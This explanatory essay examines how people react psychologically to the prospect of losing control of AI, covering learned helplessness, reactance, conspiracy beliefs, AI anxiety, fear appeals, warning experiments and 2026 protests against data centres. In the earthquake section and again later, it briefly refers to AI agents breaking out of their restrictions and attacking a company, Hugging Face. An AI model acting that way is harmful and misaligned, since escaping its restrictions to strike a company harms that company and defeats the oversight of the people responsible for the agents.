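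In the Rutgers survey, 46% were confident that AI would act in the public interest, far more than would let it make any of the five decisions alone. That total barely changed between late 2024 and August 2026, but confidence fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. The White House changed parties in the same period, so some respondents may have been judging the politicians and executives they associate with AI rather than AI itself. If so, their confidence would be weak evidence of whether they would trust an AI that no politician or executive could control.

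## How do people react when they feel powerless?

People who feel powerless may give up, resist, or adjust their hopes. Some psychologists think they also look for order elsewhere, such as in religion or conspiracy theories. Someone who has given up on controlling AI is unlikely to demand that anyone else control it, while someone who resents it might. Most research on these reactions is older than modern AI, and several newer studies measure people's opinions only once.

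### Learned helplessness

In *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, Seligman and Maier (1967) divided 24 dogs into three groups of eight. Dogs in the first group hung in a harness and received 64 electric shocks, each of which they could stop by pressing a panel with their heads. The second group received shocks that lasted just as long on average, but pressing the panel did nothing. The third group received no shocks.

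A day later, each dog went into a box divided in two by a shoulder-high barrier. On each of ten trials, the lights dimmed, and ten seconds later a shock came through the floor. A dog could avoid or stop the shock by jumping over the barrier.

| Earlier experience | Average failures to escape, out of 10 | Dogs that failed at least 9 times |
|---|---|---|
| Shocks they could stop | 2.63 | 0 of 8 |
| Similar shocks they could not stop | 7.25 | 6 of 8 |
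| No shocks | 2.25 | 1 of 8 |

Pain alone can't explain the passivity, because the first group had received the same amount of shock as the second and escaped about as well as dogs that had received none. Seligman and Maier concluded that the second group had learned that nothing they did affected the shocks. This was true in the harness, but the dogs kept behaving as if it were true in the box, where they could stop the shock by jumping the barrier. Some occasionally did jump, but went back to enduring the shock on later trials.

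In a second experiment, dogs that had first learned to escape in the box still escaped normally after a session of inescapable shocks in the harness. They also pressed the useless panel more often than dogs without this early training. Another nine dogs, which began with shocks in the box that they could not stop, had no such protection. The protection therefore came from the early experience of control rather than from merely being in the box. Seligman, Maier and Geer (1968), in *Alleviation of Learned Helplessness in the Dog*, also found that they could treat a passive dog by making it perform the escape movement over and over.

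Milder methods produced similar effects in people. Hiroto and Seligman (1975) exposed people to unpleasant tones they could not stop or gave them problems with no solution. Either experience made people worse at escaping noise and solving anagrams afterwards. Hiroto (1974) had found stronger effects in people with an external locus of control and in those who believed the task depended on chance rather than skill.

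### Is helplessness really learned?

Maier and Seligman (2016) revised their theory based on brain research in *Learned Helplessness at Fifty*. They now think that passivity is the default response to prolonged harm, and that animals avoid it by learning that they have control. On this view, the shocks would have made both groups of dogs passive, but the first group was protected because it learned that pressing the panel stopped them.

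Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023), in *From helplessness to controllability*, describe how prolonged harm strongly activates nerve cells in the brainstem that release serotonin, a chemical messenger, leading to passivity and increased fear. If an animal finds an action that stops the harm, circuits in the front of its brain detect this control and quiet those cells. These circuits also respond differently to later harm, so the protection can last. In rats, activating the brainstem cells with drugs produced the same passivity without shocks, and damaging the area prevented it.

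The results in the table fit both theories, since both predict that only the second group will be passive. But the original theory had trouble explaining why the passivity usually wears off within two or three days, which is surprisingly fast if an animal has learned a lesson about the world. (Five of the six most passive dogs in 1967 still failed every trial a week later, but by then they had also been through ten trials in the box.)

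Most of the brain research involves male rats receiving shocks to the tail. Control doesn't remove every effect of stress. Baratta and colleagues report that rats that could stop the shocks had the same rise in stress hormones as rats that couldn't. A brain-imaging study of healthy adults, *Anticipating control over aversive stimuli is mediated by the medial prefrontal cortex* (2021), links the expectation of control to a part of the human brain similar to the one studied in rats. This makes the theory more plausible for people but doesn't show that human passivity is unlearned. The commentary *Is Learned Helplessness Learned* (2021) argues that the evidence for the revision is still insufficient.

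### Could AI make people helpless?

Suppose AI systems make more and more decisions, and people find that complaining changes nothing. According to the original theory, people could learn from this that their actions don't matter, and then fail to act even when they could make a difference. If the revised theory is right, they could become passive without learning this, but only after prolonged harm.

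Reading forecasts about superhuman AI is very different from receiving 64 electric shocks. A delivery driver whose app cuts his pay every week, whatever he does, might be a closer comparison. The continuing stress might make him passive, even if he draws no conclusion about AI. Tafet and Ortiz Alonso (2025), in *Learned helplessness and learned controllability*, emphasise that people's reactions to prolonged stress depend on how much control they think they have. So an alarming forecast is unlikely to make anyone helpless by itself, but it might still affect people who already live under such stress.

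The two theories also suggest different ways of preventing passivity. Under the original theory, the main aim would be to keep people from concluding that they are powerless, while under the revised theory it would be to give them experience of actions that work. If his union got the company to change its pay formula, for example, the driver might be more likely to resist the next harmful change. But nobody knows whether that success would make him any more active about advanced AI.

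Passivity isn't always a mistake, since one citizen's letter about AI may change almost nothing. A survey in which people say they feel powerless doesn't show that those who don't write suffer from learned helplessness. Researchers would need to show that these people had an effective action available, as the dogs in the learned helplessness experiments did, and that earlier harm beyond their control had stopped them from taking it.

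### Resisting and adjusting

In 1966, the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed that people who lose a freedom, or think they are about to lose it, feel a drive to get it back, which he called reactance. It can make people want the forbidden option more, or do the opposite of what they are told. In one experiment, participants rated several records and expected to choose one to keep. When one became unavailable, they tended to rate it more highly than before.

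According to Brehm, reactance is stronger when the freedom is important and people expected to have it. A teacher whose school orders her to let AI mark essays might therefore value doing her own marking more than before, and secretly continue it. She may feel no reactance about how a company trains its most advanced model, because she never expected to have a say. If this is right, AI will provoke more resistance when it takes over familiar choices than when it creates a larger but more distant danger. A gradual loss of control might provoke little resistance if people stop using each freedom before they lose it.

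The same person can show both reactance and helplessness. In 1975, Camille Wortman and Brehm suggested that people who expect to have control try harder when they first lose it, and give up only after repeated failure. If they are right, a wave of protest against AI would be poor evidence that people will keep resisting, since the protesters might give up after several defeats.

Other people change themselves instead of the situation. Fred Rothbaum, John Weisz and Samuel Snyder called this secondary control in 1982, to distinguish it from primary control, which means changing the world to fit one's wishes. They described four forms, each of which has a possible equivalent in reactions to AI:

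- **Predictive:** people try to foresee events so that they won't be disappointed. A student might assume that AI will take the job she wants and stop hoping for it.
- **Illusory:** people align themselves with chance, for example by trusting that they are lucky.
- **Vicarious:** people identify with someone powerful. An admirer of an AI company's chief executive might share in his sense of being in charge.
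- **Interpretive:** people look for meaning in what they can't change. A retired engineer might come to see AI as humanity's successor and take some comfort in that.

Rothbaum and his colleagues argued that psychologists had been too quick to treat passive behaviour as a sign that people had given up on control. Someone who stops trying to change a situation may be seeking another kind of control by working hard to come to terms with it. People can also combine the two, like a campaigner who accepts that she may fail and keeps campaigning. So if a survey finds that people are calm about AI, they may trust the safeguards, or they may have accepted a danger they still believe is there, which may make their lives better but doesn't reduce the danger.

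### Do people look for order elsewhere?

The theory of compensatory control predicts that people who feel they have little control will put more faith in something else that seems to impose order. In a 2008 study by Aaron Kay and colleagues, people who recalled a positive event they had not controlled reported a stronger belief in a God who controls the world than people who recalled one they had controlled. The researchers also linked low personal control to support for government control.

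In the same year, Jennifer Whitson and Adam Galinsky reported that people who lacked control saw patterns that were not there. In one experiment, some participants received random feedback on a task, regardless of their answers. They then saw more images than other participants did in grainy pictures that contained none. In other experiments, people who had recalled a situation they could not control were more likely to suspect a conspiracy behind ambiguous events.

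Other researchers have failed to reproduce either kind of result. In 2018, Michiel van Elk and Paul Lodder published a series of experiments in which they tried to lower people's sense of control, but this did not reliably make people see more illusory patterns. Suzanne Hoogeveen and colleagues, including Kay himself, repeated the experiment on belief in God with 829 people in the United States and the Netherlands. Recalling a lack of control did not strengthen belief in a controlling God in either country. Americans who generally felt less in control believed more strongly in such a God, but the Dutch showed no such correlation.

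Having people remember an uncontrollable event for a few minutes may be too weak a method to change their religious beliefs. Lasting powerlessness might have a larger effect, and people have often turned to ritual when facing natural dangers. But if the method was too weak, the original experiments are also much weaker evidence. The failed replications are a good reason not to assume that fear of AI will drive people towards religion or conspiracy theories.

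Compensatory control theory could also explain why so many Americans want the government to keep AI under human control, but people have a practical reason to want this too, since they can't control AI companies themselves. To support the theory, researchers would need to show that feeling powerless increases faith in the government even when the government can do nothing about the problem.

### Conspiracy beliefs about AI

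In *Suspicious of AI?*, Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues (2025) studied two kinds of belief: that powerful people secretly use AI to control society, and that AI itself is plotting to control it. In a survey of 300 Americans, people who believed one tended to believe the other (a correlation of 0.78), so the researchers combined them into one score.

People who felt more powerless because of AI believed more strongly in these conspiracies (a correlation of 0.53), but believing in a conspiracy may have made them feel powerless, rather than the reverse. Most participants reported very little powerlessness, and the average was 1.98 on a scale from 1 to 7.

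Zhao and colleagues then tested four possible explanations for why people who saw AI as more autonomous believed more in conspiracies: powerlessness, lack of control, perceived threat to oneself, and perceived threat to society. Perceived threat to society explained the largest part of the link, lack of control explained a small part, and powerlessness had no significant role of its own. But people who scored high on one of these measures usually scored high on the others, so their effects are hard to separate.

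The researchers also ran three experiments in which participants read about an imaginary AI, which was a shopping assistant in two experiments and a banking chatbot in the other. They randomly varied whether the AI needed input from users or worked without it, and whether it served the users' interests or the company's.

| Experiment | Participants | Needs user input | Works without it | Serves users | Serves the company |
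|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping, US | 400 | 2.83 | 3.74 | 2.97 | 3.61 |
| Banking, US | 400 | 2.59 | 3.13 | 2.60 | 3.10 |
| Shopping, US and China | 797 | 2.73 | 3.43 | 2.70 | 3.45 |

The figures are average conspiracy beliefs on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers assigned the descriptions at random, so they could conclude that the descriptions caused the differences. Descriptions of an AI that worked on its own, or served the company, made people more suspicious in all three experiments. Still, every average was below the midpoint of 4, so participants leaned towards rejecting the conspiracies.

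These experiments don't test compensatory control, because the researchers didn't measure whether the descriptions made people feel powerless. The descriptions of autonomous AI also raised the possibility that it would invade people's privacy, so participants may have objected more to surveillance than to the AI's independence. In the experiment run in both countries, Americans believed in conspiracies more than Chinese participants did, and differences in concern about privacy partly explained this.

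Some of the suspicions may also be reasonable. One survey statement was that governments and corporations use AI to monitor people constantly and infringe on their privacy. Someone could agree with it because she believes in a secret plot, or because she has read about her city's facial recognition cameras.

### Perceived control and the threat to careers

Liang and Du (2026) surveyed 548 students in China, most of them in the humanities and social sciences, for *Mechanisms underlying university students' perceived AI threat*. They used "threat" to mean damage to the students' own careers and skills. Students who thought they could manage AI-related changes felt slightly less threatened. With other factors held constant, students one standard deviation higher in perceived control scored, on average, 0.135 standard deviations lower on threat.

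Liang and Du found that students who felt less control felt more threatened (−0.135), but the belief that learning to work with AI would not pay off was a stronger predictor of threat (0.341). Being overloaded with work had the largest total association with threat (0.494). Students who were more overloaded also felt less control (−0.280). Multiplying −0.280 by −0.135 gives 0.038, so perceived control could account for only about 8% of the total association between overload and threat.

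The researchers' full model accounted for 42.9% of the variation in perceived threat, compared with 41.9% without perceived control. The study therefore gives little support to the idea that making students feel more in control would greatly reduce their fears. It is also correlational, so students may feel that AI is beyond their control because they already see it as a threat. The students were worried about finding work, which is a different concern from whether anyone could shut down a dangerous system.

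Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity*, asked 159 American adults about the technological singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and begins to improve itself. One question was whether they worried that AI would become uncontrollable. On average, participants were slightly fearful of the singularity (3.38 on a scale from 1 to 5) but had a fairly positive attitude to AI (4.79 out of 7).

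More fearful people had less positive attitudes toward AI (a correlation of −0.30). But in a model that also included general feelings about the singularity, such as optimism, the link became positive (0.317). That positive sign may be misleading, because fear and general feelings overlapped a lot and the sample was small. The study is also correlational, so it can't show that frightening people would make them like AI, and it did not measure whether people felt powerless.

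### When does worry about AI need treatment?

Psychiatrists do not recognise a separate disorder called AI anxiety. *Artificial intelligence anxiety* (Jo, 2026), a review of the research, describes it as a reaction to stress that can worsen existing problems such as anxiety or depression. People may fear failing to keep up with AI, losing a job or role, or having AI monitor them and make decisions that nobody explains. They may also fear a catastrophe or feel uneasy about machines that seem human. Jo uses "loss-of-control anxiety" to mean the fear of monitoring and unexplained decisions, and classes the fear that AI will escape human control as a fear of catastrophe.

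Someone who worries when she reads about AI, talks to friends about it and then gets on with her day probably doesn't need treatment. Jo advises clinicians to look for fear that is persistent and out of proportion to the actual threat, and for how it affects the person's life. Warning signs include losing sleep, doing worse at work or school, withdrawing from other people and having suicidal thoughts. Clinicians should also check whether a patient has a fixed and unrealistic belief, such as that an AI is personally controlling her.

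Experts disagree so much about the threat that it is hard to tell whether a patient's fear of humans losing control of AI is out of proportion. How the fear affects her life is therefore a better guide to whether she needs help than her estimate of the chance of catastrophe. She may need treatment if she has stopped sleeping, even if her estimate is accurate.

Nobody knows how many people have AI-related distress that needs treatment. Jo calls for research on how common AI anxiety is in the general population, since existing studies have mostly covered students, workers and people who use technology. Polls in which most people say they are worried about AI don't show how many need treatment, because they don't measure whether the worry disrupts people's lives.

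Some evidence links stress from AI to poor mental health. Jo cites a survey of 217 Romanian adults in which this stress accounted for about 12% of the variation in anxiety and about 10% in depressive symptoms. But people who are already anxious may find AI more stressful, and the researchers used a measure of stress from technology that was not designed for AI anxiety.

Few studies have tested treatments for AI anxiety, so Jo mostly suggests adapting methods therapists use for other problems. One is cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps patients question frightening thoughts and gradually face what they avoid. A translator who is afraid to open a chatbot could start by using it to summarise a short document and find out that she can cope. This exercise would not test a fear that future AI will escape human control, because using today's chatbot safely gives her very little evidence about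 whether it will.

Jo also suggests helping patients see AI as a tool they can understand and manage. That may be accurate for a translation program, but a therapist can't promise that people could manage superhuman AI. Jo's other suggestion, acceptance and commitment therapy, doesn't require that promise, because it teaches patients to live by their values despite uncertainty. A patient could spend more time with her children, or volunteer for a group that campaigns for AI safety, without first deciding how likely a catastrophe is.

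## When does fear of AI lead to resignation, and when to action?

Someone who fears AI may campaign against it, change careers or stop thinking about it. Research on other dangers suggests that the choice depends partly on whether people believe anything they do would help. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about whether a settled future would be a reason to do nothing. Most experiments with warnings about AI took place before the summer of 2026 and measured opinions and preferences rather than what people went on to do.

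### The idle argument

Ancient philosophers had a name for one case for doing nothing. They called it the idle argument, because anyone who accepted it would never do anything at all. Cicero set it out in *On Fate*, a Latin work of 44 BC that The Logic Museum reproduces with an English translation. It has four steps:

1. If it is fated that you will recover from this illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
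2. If it is fated that you will not recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. One or the other is fated.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

Cicero notes that the argument works the same way if we replace "it is fated" with "it has always been true". That version is harder to dismiss today, since people who don't believe in fate may still accept that there is already a fact about whether AI will escape human control by 2050.

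The Greek philosopher Chrysippus believed in fate but rejected the argument. He thought some events are fated on their own, such as the day of Socrates' death, while others are fated only together with something else. If Milo is fated to wrestle at Olympia, it doesn't follow that he will wrestle whether or not he has an opponent, because nobody can wrestle alone. In the same way, a patient may be fated to call a doctor and to recover as a result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this reply "exactly right".

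The argument goes wrong because an outcome can be settled in advance and still depend on what somebody does. In an invented example, 50 of 100 similar patients call a doctor, and 45 of them recover. Of the 50 who don't call one, 15 recover. Afterwards, it is correct to say that each of the 60 patients who recovered was always going to recover. But calling a doctor raised the chance of recovery from 30% to 90%, a contingency of 0.6.

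Another Greek philosopher, Carneades, thought that Chrysippus had left a harder problem unanswered. He argued that if earlier causes make everything necessary, including the patient's decision to call the doctor, then nothing is in our power. He was sure that some things are, so he concluded that not everything happens by fate. Philosophers still disagree about this, but their dispute is no reason to do nothing. Even if a campaigner's decision has causes that go back to before she was born, parliament may still pass a law because of her campaign.

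### "Advanced AI is coming anyway"

The idle argument, applied to AI, would be that AI will either escape human control or not, so safety work is pointless. Chrysippus's reply would be that AI may stay under control because people did that work.

People who say that advanced AI is coming anyway usually mean that companies and countries compete so hard that if one stops, another will carry on. Evidence can count for or against this claim. It may be true when a single company stops, since its rivals would hire its staff and buy its chips, but false when a treaty covers all the competitors.

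It also matters what is supposed to be inevitable. According to Axios' *An AI hate wave is here*, published in May 2026, executives at several leading AI companies see AI as no more avoidable than the rise of the internet. Arun Bahl, who runs a smaller AI company, told Axios that "some version of AI is inevitable" but that people can choose which version. Avriel Epps of the University of California, Riverside, accepted that the underlying technology is here to stay, but not that it must become indispensable or replace people. Even if somebody is bound to build superhuman AI, that doesn't settle when or with what safeguards. Its arrival is more like Milo's match than Socrates' death because it requires chips, electricity, buildings and money, all of which somebody could withhold.

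People can think their own effort makes little difference without being fatalists. Suppose a town council is about to vote on a data centre and 400 residents plan to object. A nurse stays at home because she expects her neighbours to win without her, though if all 400 reason this way, nobody will turn up. A fatalist would stay at home even if her objection would decide the outcome.

Edward Lee, an engineer who has written software for 40 years, answers no to the title question of *Are We Losing Control?* because he thinks "we never had control". He argues that nobody designs technology from the top down. He borrows an example from the French philosopher Alain, who wrote that Breton fishermen copy their boats from other boats. Bad boats sink and nobody copies them, so in a sense the sea designs the boats. Lee thinks software develops in much the same way. Engineers introduce variations, mostly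 shaped by the tools they already have, and users decide which survive. Facebook, for example, changes its users, who then change Facebook.

Lee says that people should not give up, though his view sounds fatalistic. He argues that technology and culture shape each other, so a change anywhere in this loop can alter the outcome, and he compares this to turning a supertanker with gentle nudges. He expects little from bans on particular technologies and more from public education and from incentives and penalties, including for users.

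Lee means control over the direction of technology as a whole. Bengio and colleagues mean the ability to influence or halt a particular system, which an engineer can have over a chatbot even if nobody controls how chatbots develop overall. So Lee's answer doesn't show that people have already lost control of AI in the sense that worries AI researchers. His pessimism about bans is also debatable. His main evidence is that privacy laws have done little for privacy, but governments did phase out most of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer after agreeing to do so in 1987. Laws can also affect which technologies spread. If people copy the boats that don't sink, a law that keeps dangerous boats in harbour also affects which ones they copy.

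### Threat, efficacy and the critical point

People can also give up without being persuaded by an argument, because they are frightened and see no way out. A fear appeal is a message that tries to get people to follow some advice by stressing how severe and likely a danger is. By the early 1990s, researchers could explain why fear appeals often work, but not why some seemed to backfire. Kim Witte, a communication researcher, proposed an explanation, the extended parallel process model, in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992).

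*Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995) describes two judgements people make when they hear a warning. They first judge the threat, meaning how bad the harm would be and how likely it is to happen to them. They go on to judge efficacy only if the threat seems serious. Efficacy means whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out.

| Perceived threat | Perceived efficacy | Predicted response | Someone warned about skin cancer |
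|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High or low | None | Ignores the warning |
| High | High | Danger control: people try to reduce the danger | Wears sunscreen |
| High | Low | Fear control: people try to reduce their fear | Refuses to think about it |

Fear control can take the form of avoiding the subject, denying the danger or dismissing the warning as manipulation. People switch to it at what Witte calls the critical point, where perceived threat begins to outweigh perceived efficacy. Suppose a man rates his efficacy at 6 out of 10. As warnings raise his sense of threat from 3 to 5, he becomes more willing to act. When a more alarming warning raises it to 7, he gives up and tries to calm himself instead. In this model, a more frightening message can therefore reduce action even if it is accurate.

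Witte gives two examples from real hazards. Radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses and causes lung cancer, is cheap to test for and fairly easy to deal with, but Americans largely ignored warnings about it in the 1980s because they didn't feel threatened. After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, some European governments tried to reassure people that their own reactors were safe. A poll near two French nuclear power stations found that only 11% wanted information about the risk of an accident. Another 40% wanted to know how the authorities would protect them if one happened, and 43% wanted to know about preventing accidents and about the effects of radioactivity, so most people seem to have been asking about efficacy.

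She also suggests that hazards high on both of Slovic's factors, as superhuman AI probably is, tend to combine high threat with low efficacy. If the model is right, a speaker who convinces an audience that AI may kill everyone, without telling them what they can do about it, will produce a lot of denial.

The model fits AI badly in one respect. Witte classes angry protests by a reactor's neighbours as fear control, alongside denial. But while a sunbather can protect herself with sunscreen, the neighbours can't repair the reactor, so protest may be the only thing they can do to reduce the danger. Almost everyone who is worried about losing control of AI is in the same position. Anyone who applies the model to AI therefore has to count political action as a possible form of danger control.

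### Do frightening messages backfire?

In 2015, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of 127 articles on fear appeals, which covered 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each study compared the attitudes, intentions or behaviour of people who saw a frightening message with those of a comparison group.

On average, the frightening messages moved people in the recommended direction by 0.29 standard deviations. If half of the comparison group followed the advice, that effect would mean about 61% of the people who saw the messages did. In the University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015), Albarracín says there are "no identifiable circumstances" in which such messages backfire.

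This supports only half of Witte's model. As she would expect, the messages worked better when they also explained how to avoid the danger. But messages without that advice still helped a little on average, even though her model suggests that many of them should have done harm.

Frightening people about AI could still backfire. The studies date from 1962 to 2014, and many were about health, where people often already know what to do. A smoker who reads about lung cancer, for example, already knows that he could quit. Even a health message without advice may therefore reach people with fairly high efficacy, which is unlikely with a message about superhuman AI. Some people in the studies may also have given up without this showing in the average. And the messages worked better when they recommended something people had to do only once, so fear may be better at getting people to sign a petition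 about AI than to campaign for years.

### Earthquakes and badly designed buildings

People may conclude that because nobody can prevent an earthquake, nobody can prevent the damage. The psychologist John McClure, who has studied this kind of fatalism for years, thinks the news often makes it worse by showing earthquake damage as indiscriminate, when in fact one building may collapse while others nearby stay standing.

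McClure (2013) describes a 2001 experiment in which people read about earthquakes that damaged either particular buildings or buildings in general. Those who read about particular buildings thought the damage was more preventable and were more likely to blame the design. McClure, Sutton and Wilson (2007) reported three studies based on news reports of the earthquakes in Kobe, Japan, and Northridge, California, which included comments from engineers. When the reports mentioned that the damaged buildings were poorly designed, participants again blamed the design more and saw the damage as more preventable. McClure told NZSM Online that news organisations and public agencies could reduce fatalism by changing how they describe damage.

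The evidence for that advice is limited. McClure himself wrote in 2013 that such messages can change beliefs about causes, "if not fatalism itself". The participants judged written scenarios, and people who come to believe that good design saves lives may still never pay to strengthen their own houses.

Still, the distinction between a hazard and its damage is useful for AI. Even if nobody can stop the development of more capable AI, people may be able to prevent the harm. News reports could influence whether readers believe this. One report of the attack on Hugging Face might say that AI agents broke out and struck a company, as if describing a storm. Another might explain which restrictions failed, why, and whether a rival's would have held. On McClure's evidence, readers of the second report would probably see future attacks as more preventable.

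The comparison with earthquakes fails for the worst cases. After an earthquake, engineers can compare the buildings that fell with those that survived. A loss of control that affected the whole world would leave no unaffected places for comparison, so people can learn this way only from smaller incidents. Engineers also know how to design buildings that survive earthquakes, whereas nobody has shown that current methods could control a superhuman AI. An official who told people that these methods could do so might make them less fatalistic by giving them an illusion of control.

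### Warnings about AI

Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether people worry more when AI seems closer. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes their March 2024 experiment with 2,440 American adults. Three groups each read that experts expected AI able to replace workers in many professions to arrive in either 2026, 2030 or 2060. A fourth group read no date. Everyone then estimated when machines would take over their own job and other people's, and gave opinions on policies such as retraining and limits on automation.

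The dates made little difference. Together, the three groups that read one were slightly more worried about unemployment than the group that didn't, but their views on policy barely changed. Oddly, only the most distant date, 2060, clearly raised people's worry about losing their job. Menon and Zhang suggest that this date may have seemed more credible. According to the university's summary, shorter timelines also made people slightly more anxious, which is hard to reconcile with the 2060 result. Because the warnings caused so little fear, the experiment provides almost no evidence on whether fear leads to resignation. It does suggest that campaigners can't create demand for regulation just by predicting an earlier date.

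Some critics worry that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three online experiments, published in April 2025, with more than 10,000 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. According to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its present harms, such as discrimination, or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more afraid of catastrophe, but present harms still worried them more.

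In the experiments, fear of extinction didn't stop people from caring about biased software. This is mild evidence that such fear doesn't make people give up on AI altogether, since people who had given up might have stopped caring about bias too. But the experiments measured worry, and people can worry about both dangers without acting on either.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked the most direct question about action in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. On 20–21 October 2025, they asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to do something, such as sign a petition or contact their representative. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each participant answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages each time. A message scores well if people choose it as the most compelling much more often than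 as the least.

Messages about jobs scored highest overall, and messages about children also did well. Those about weapons of mass destruction came in the middle. Messages about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, though it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues compared 18 messages with each other but not with a group that saw no message, so their test can't show that existential risk doesn't mobilise people, as they conclude. Even if all 18 made people more likely to sign a petition, one theme would still come last. Participants were also predicting their own behaviour, and nobody checked whether they signed anything. In focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, because they thought it was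 up to them to retrain. So even the winning theme might lead more people to retrain than to sign petitions.

The paper also openly advocates mobilising the public to demand regulation, and two of its four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies which groups would be easiest to mobilise. Its authors take the danger of extinction seriously, so the low score for existential risk did not favour their cause. They attribute the score to people avoiding reminders of death, underestimating exponential growth and struggling with dangers unlike anything in their own lives, but they acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that this happens with AI.

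They hope that anger about present harms will produce laws that also help with catastrophic harms. For example, politicians alarmed that teenagers have died by suicide after talking to chatbots might require companies to test every model before release and let outsiders audit it. But they admit that politicians might stop at age limits for chatbots, which would do nothing about loss of control.

All of these experiments were run before AI agents attacked a real company, so people may respond differently to the same warnings now. None of the experiments compared a warning about AI with the same warning plus something effective to do, which is the comparison needed to test Witte's model.

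### When people think AI has predicted them

People may also act as if the future were settled because they think a machine has predicted it. Naito and Shirado (2026) tested this in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, using a version of Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle from decision theory. The study was about prediction and did not try to frighten participants.

Participants saw two boxes. Box A held $1, and Box B held either $3 or nothing. They could take both boxes or only Box B. An AI had supposedly predicted their choice, and had put $3 in Box B only if it predicted they would take Box B alone. Participants also read that nothing they did now could change what was in Box B.

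Taking both boxes yields a dollar more, whatever Box B contains. But a participant who thinks the AI can foresee her choice may reason that if she is the kind of person who takes both, Box B is probably empty. She then takes only Box B and gives up a guaranteed dollar. In the first two studies, the researchers compared the AI with a random device.

| Study | Participants | Left the dollar: AI prediction | Left the dollar: random device |
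|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 41% | 26% |
| 2, after exchanging messages with the AI or watching a random draw | 601 in both versions | 42% | 15% |
| 2, without this step | as above | 45% | 15% |

The AI was fictional and made no predictions. In another study, 201 people played five rounds and saw the result after each one. For some, the "prediction" was always that they would take both boxes. In the last round, 31% of this group still left the dollar, about twice the share who did so with a random device in the second study.

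Taking both boxes looks a lot like the idle argument, because it assumes the choice can't affect what is in them. That reasoning is sound in this game, where the money was or wasn't in the box before anyone chose, but it fails in Cicero's example, where the doctor can affect the illness. "It's already settled" is a good reason to ignore an outcome only if the outcome doesn't depend on the choice.

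The study gives only weak support for the idea that the public will give up if AI systems, or the people who build them, predict that nobody can stop AI. The predictions were about the participant's own choice, with a dollar at stake. In made-up situations such as a job interview, predictions from human experts had a somewhat larger effect than those from AI. People's beliefs about free will also had no detectable link with what they chose. Still, a prediction of defeat can be self-fulfilling. If residents hear that a data centre is certain to be approved and skip the council meeting, the council will probably approve it.

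### What people did in 2026

In 2026, many residents turned up at local meetings to oppose data centres. Developers cancelled a record number of projects in the first quarter amid local resistance, according to Heatmap Pro figures reported by Axios. Morgan Stanley analysts described public opposition as an emerging "binding constraint", above all on building data centres. Among Americans surveyed by the Annenberg center, opposition to having a data centre nearby had grown further by the summer.

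The record doesn't show how many projects the protesters stopped. Developers may have cancelled more data centres partly because they had proposed more, and some may have built elsewhere instead. But investors took the opposition seriously, and AI companies need data centres to train and run their models. That is hard to reconcile with the belief that nothing the public does can slow AI.

These protests are poor evidence that fear of losing control of AI leads to action. According to Axios, people were worried about their jobs, their electricity bills, the environment and the rich getting richer. Someone who opposes a data centre because of their electricity bill may still do more to slow AI than someone who fears extinction but doesn't protest. Slowing AI might give researchers more time, but it would not necessarily make AI safer.

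Local opposition to data centres does fit what Witte says about efficacy. The threat is in a specific place, the council has the power to refuse it, and residents find out within months whether they have won. Someone who wants a treaty on superhuman AI has none of these advantages. This may be why people organise against data centres but do no more about AI itself than answer poll questions.

Telling people that AI is inevitable can also annoy them. In May 2026, the crowd at a graduation ceremony in Florida booed Gloria Caulfield, a property executive, for calling AI the next Industrial Revolution. Booing takes little effort, though, so it is weak evidence of whether the graduates went on to take any action.

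The people with the most influence over advanced AI work at the companies that build it. In September, some of them acted on their fears against their own interests or their employers'. A researcher quit Anthropic, and the company's chief executive called for a slowdown. Both presumably knew a lot about the danger, and that knowledge did not make them passive. But they had a much better chance of changing something than an ordinary citizen does, so their actions don't show how a frightened electrician or teacher would react.

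A campaign group could find out more by sending all its supporters the same warning about losing control of AI. Half of them, chosen at random, would also get the date of a public hearing and the names of the officials who will decide. The group could count how many in each half contact those officials and how many unsubscribe.

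## What do people conclude from comparisons with animals, aliens and conquered peoples?

Many warnings about AI compare it with something familiar. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, uses the example of gorillas, and other writers have used sparrows, aliens and the Spanish conquest of Mexico. Comparisons are hard to avoid because nobody has lived alongside a superhuman AI. They can show what might happen when one side becomes far more powerful than the other, but they can also lead people to believe things about AI that are true only of what it is being compared with.

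### How an analogy works

The psychologist Dedre Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, argued that an analogy takes a familiar case (the source) and carries its relations over to a less familiar one (the target). Relations link two or more things, as in "planets revolve around the sun", while attributes describe only one, as in "the sun is yellow". When a teacher says that an atom is like the solar system, students conclude that electrons revolve around the nucleus, not that the nucleus is yellow.

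People also leave some relations out of an analogy. The sun is both heavier and hotter than the planets, but when people compare the atom to the solar system, they carry over only "heavier". Gentner argues that this is because people prefer relations that belong to a connected system. The sun's greater mass and its attraction help explain why the planets orbit it, while its heat does not.

Once people have matched the two cases, they use what they know about the source to fill gaps in what they know about the target. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, calls these inferences candidate inferences because they may be wrong. Careful reasoners check that the parts of the two cases correspond consistently and that the inference fits what they already know about the target. If they have a goal, they also check that the inference is relevant to it.

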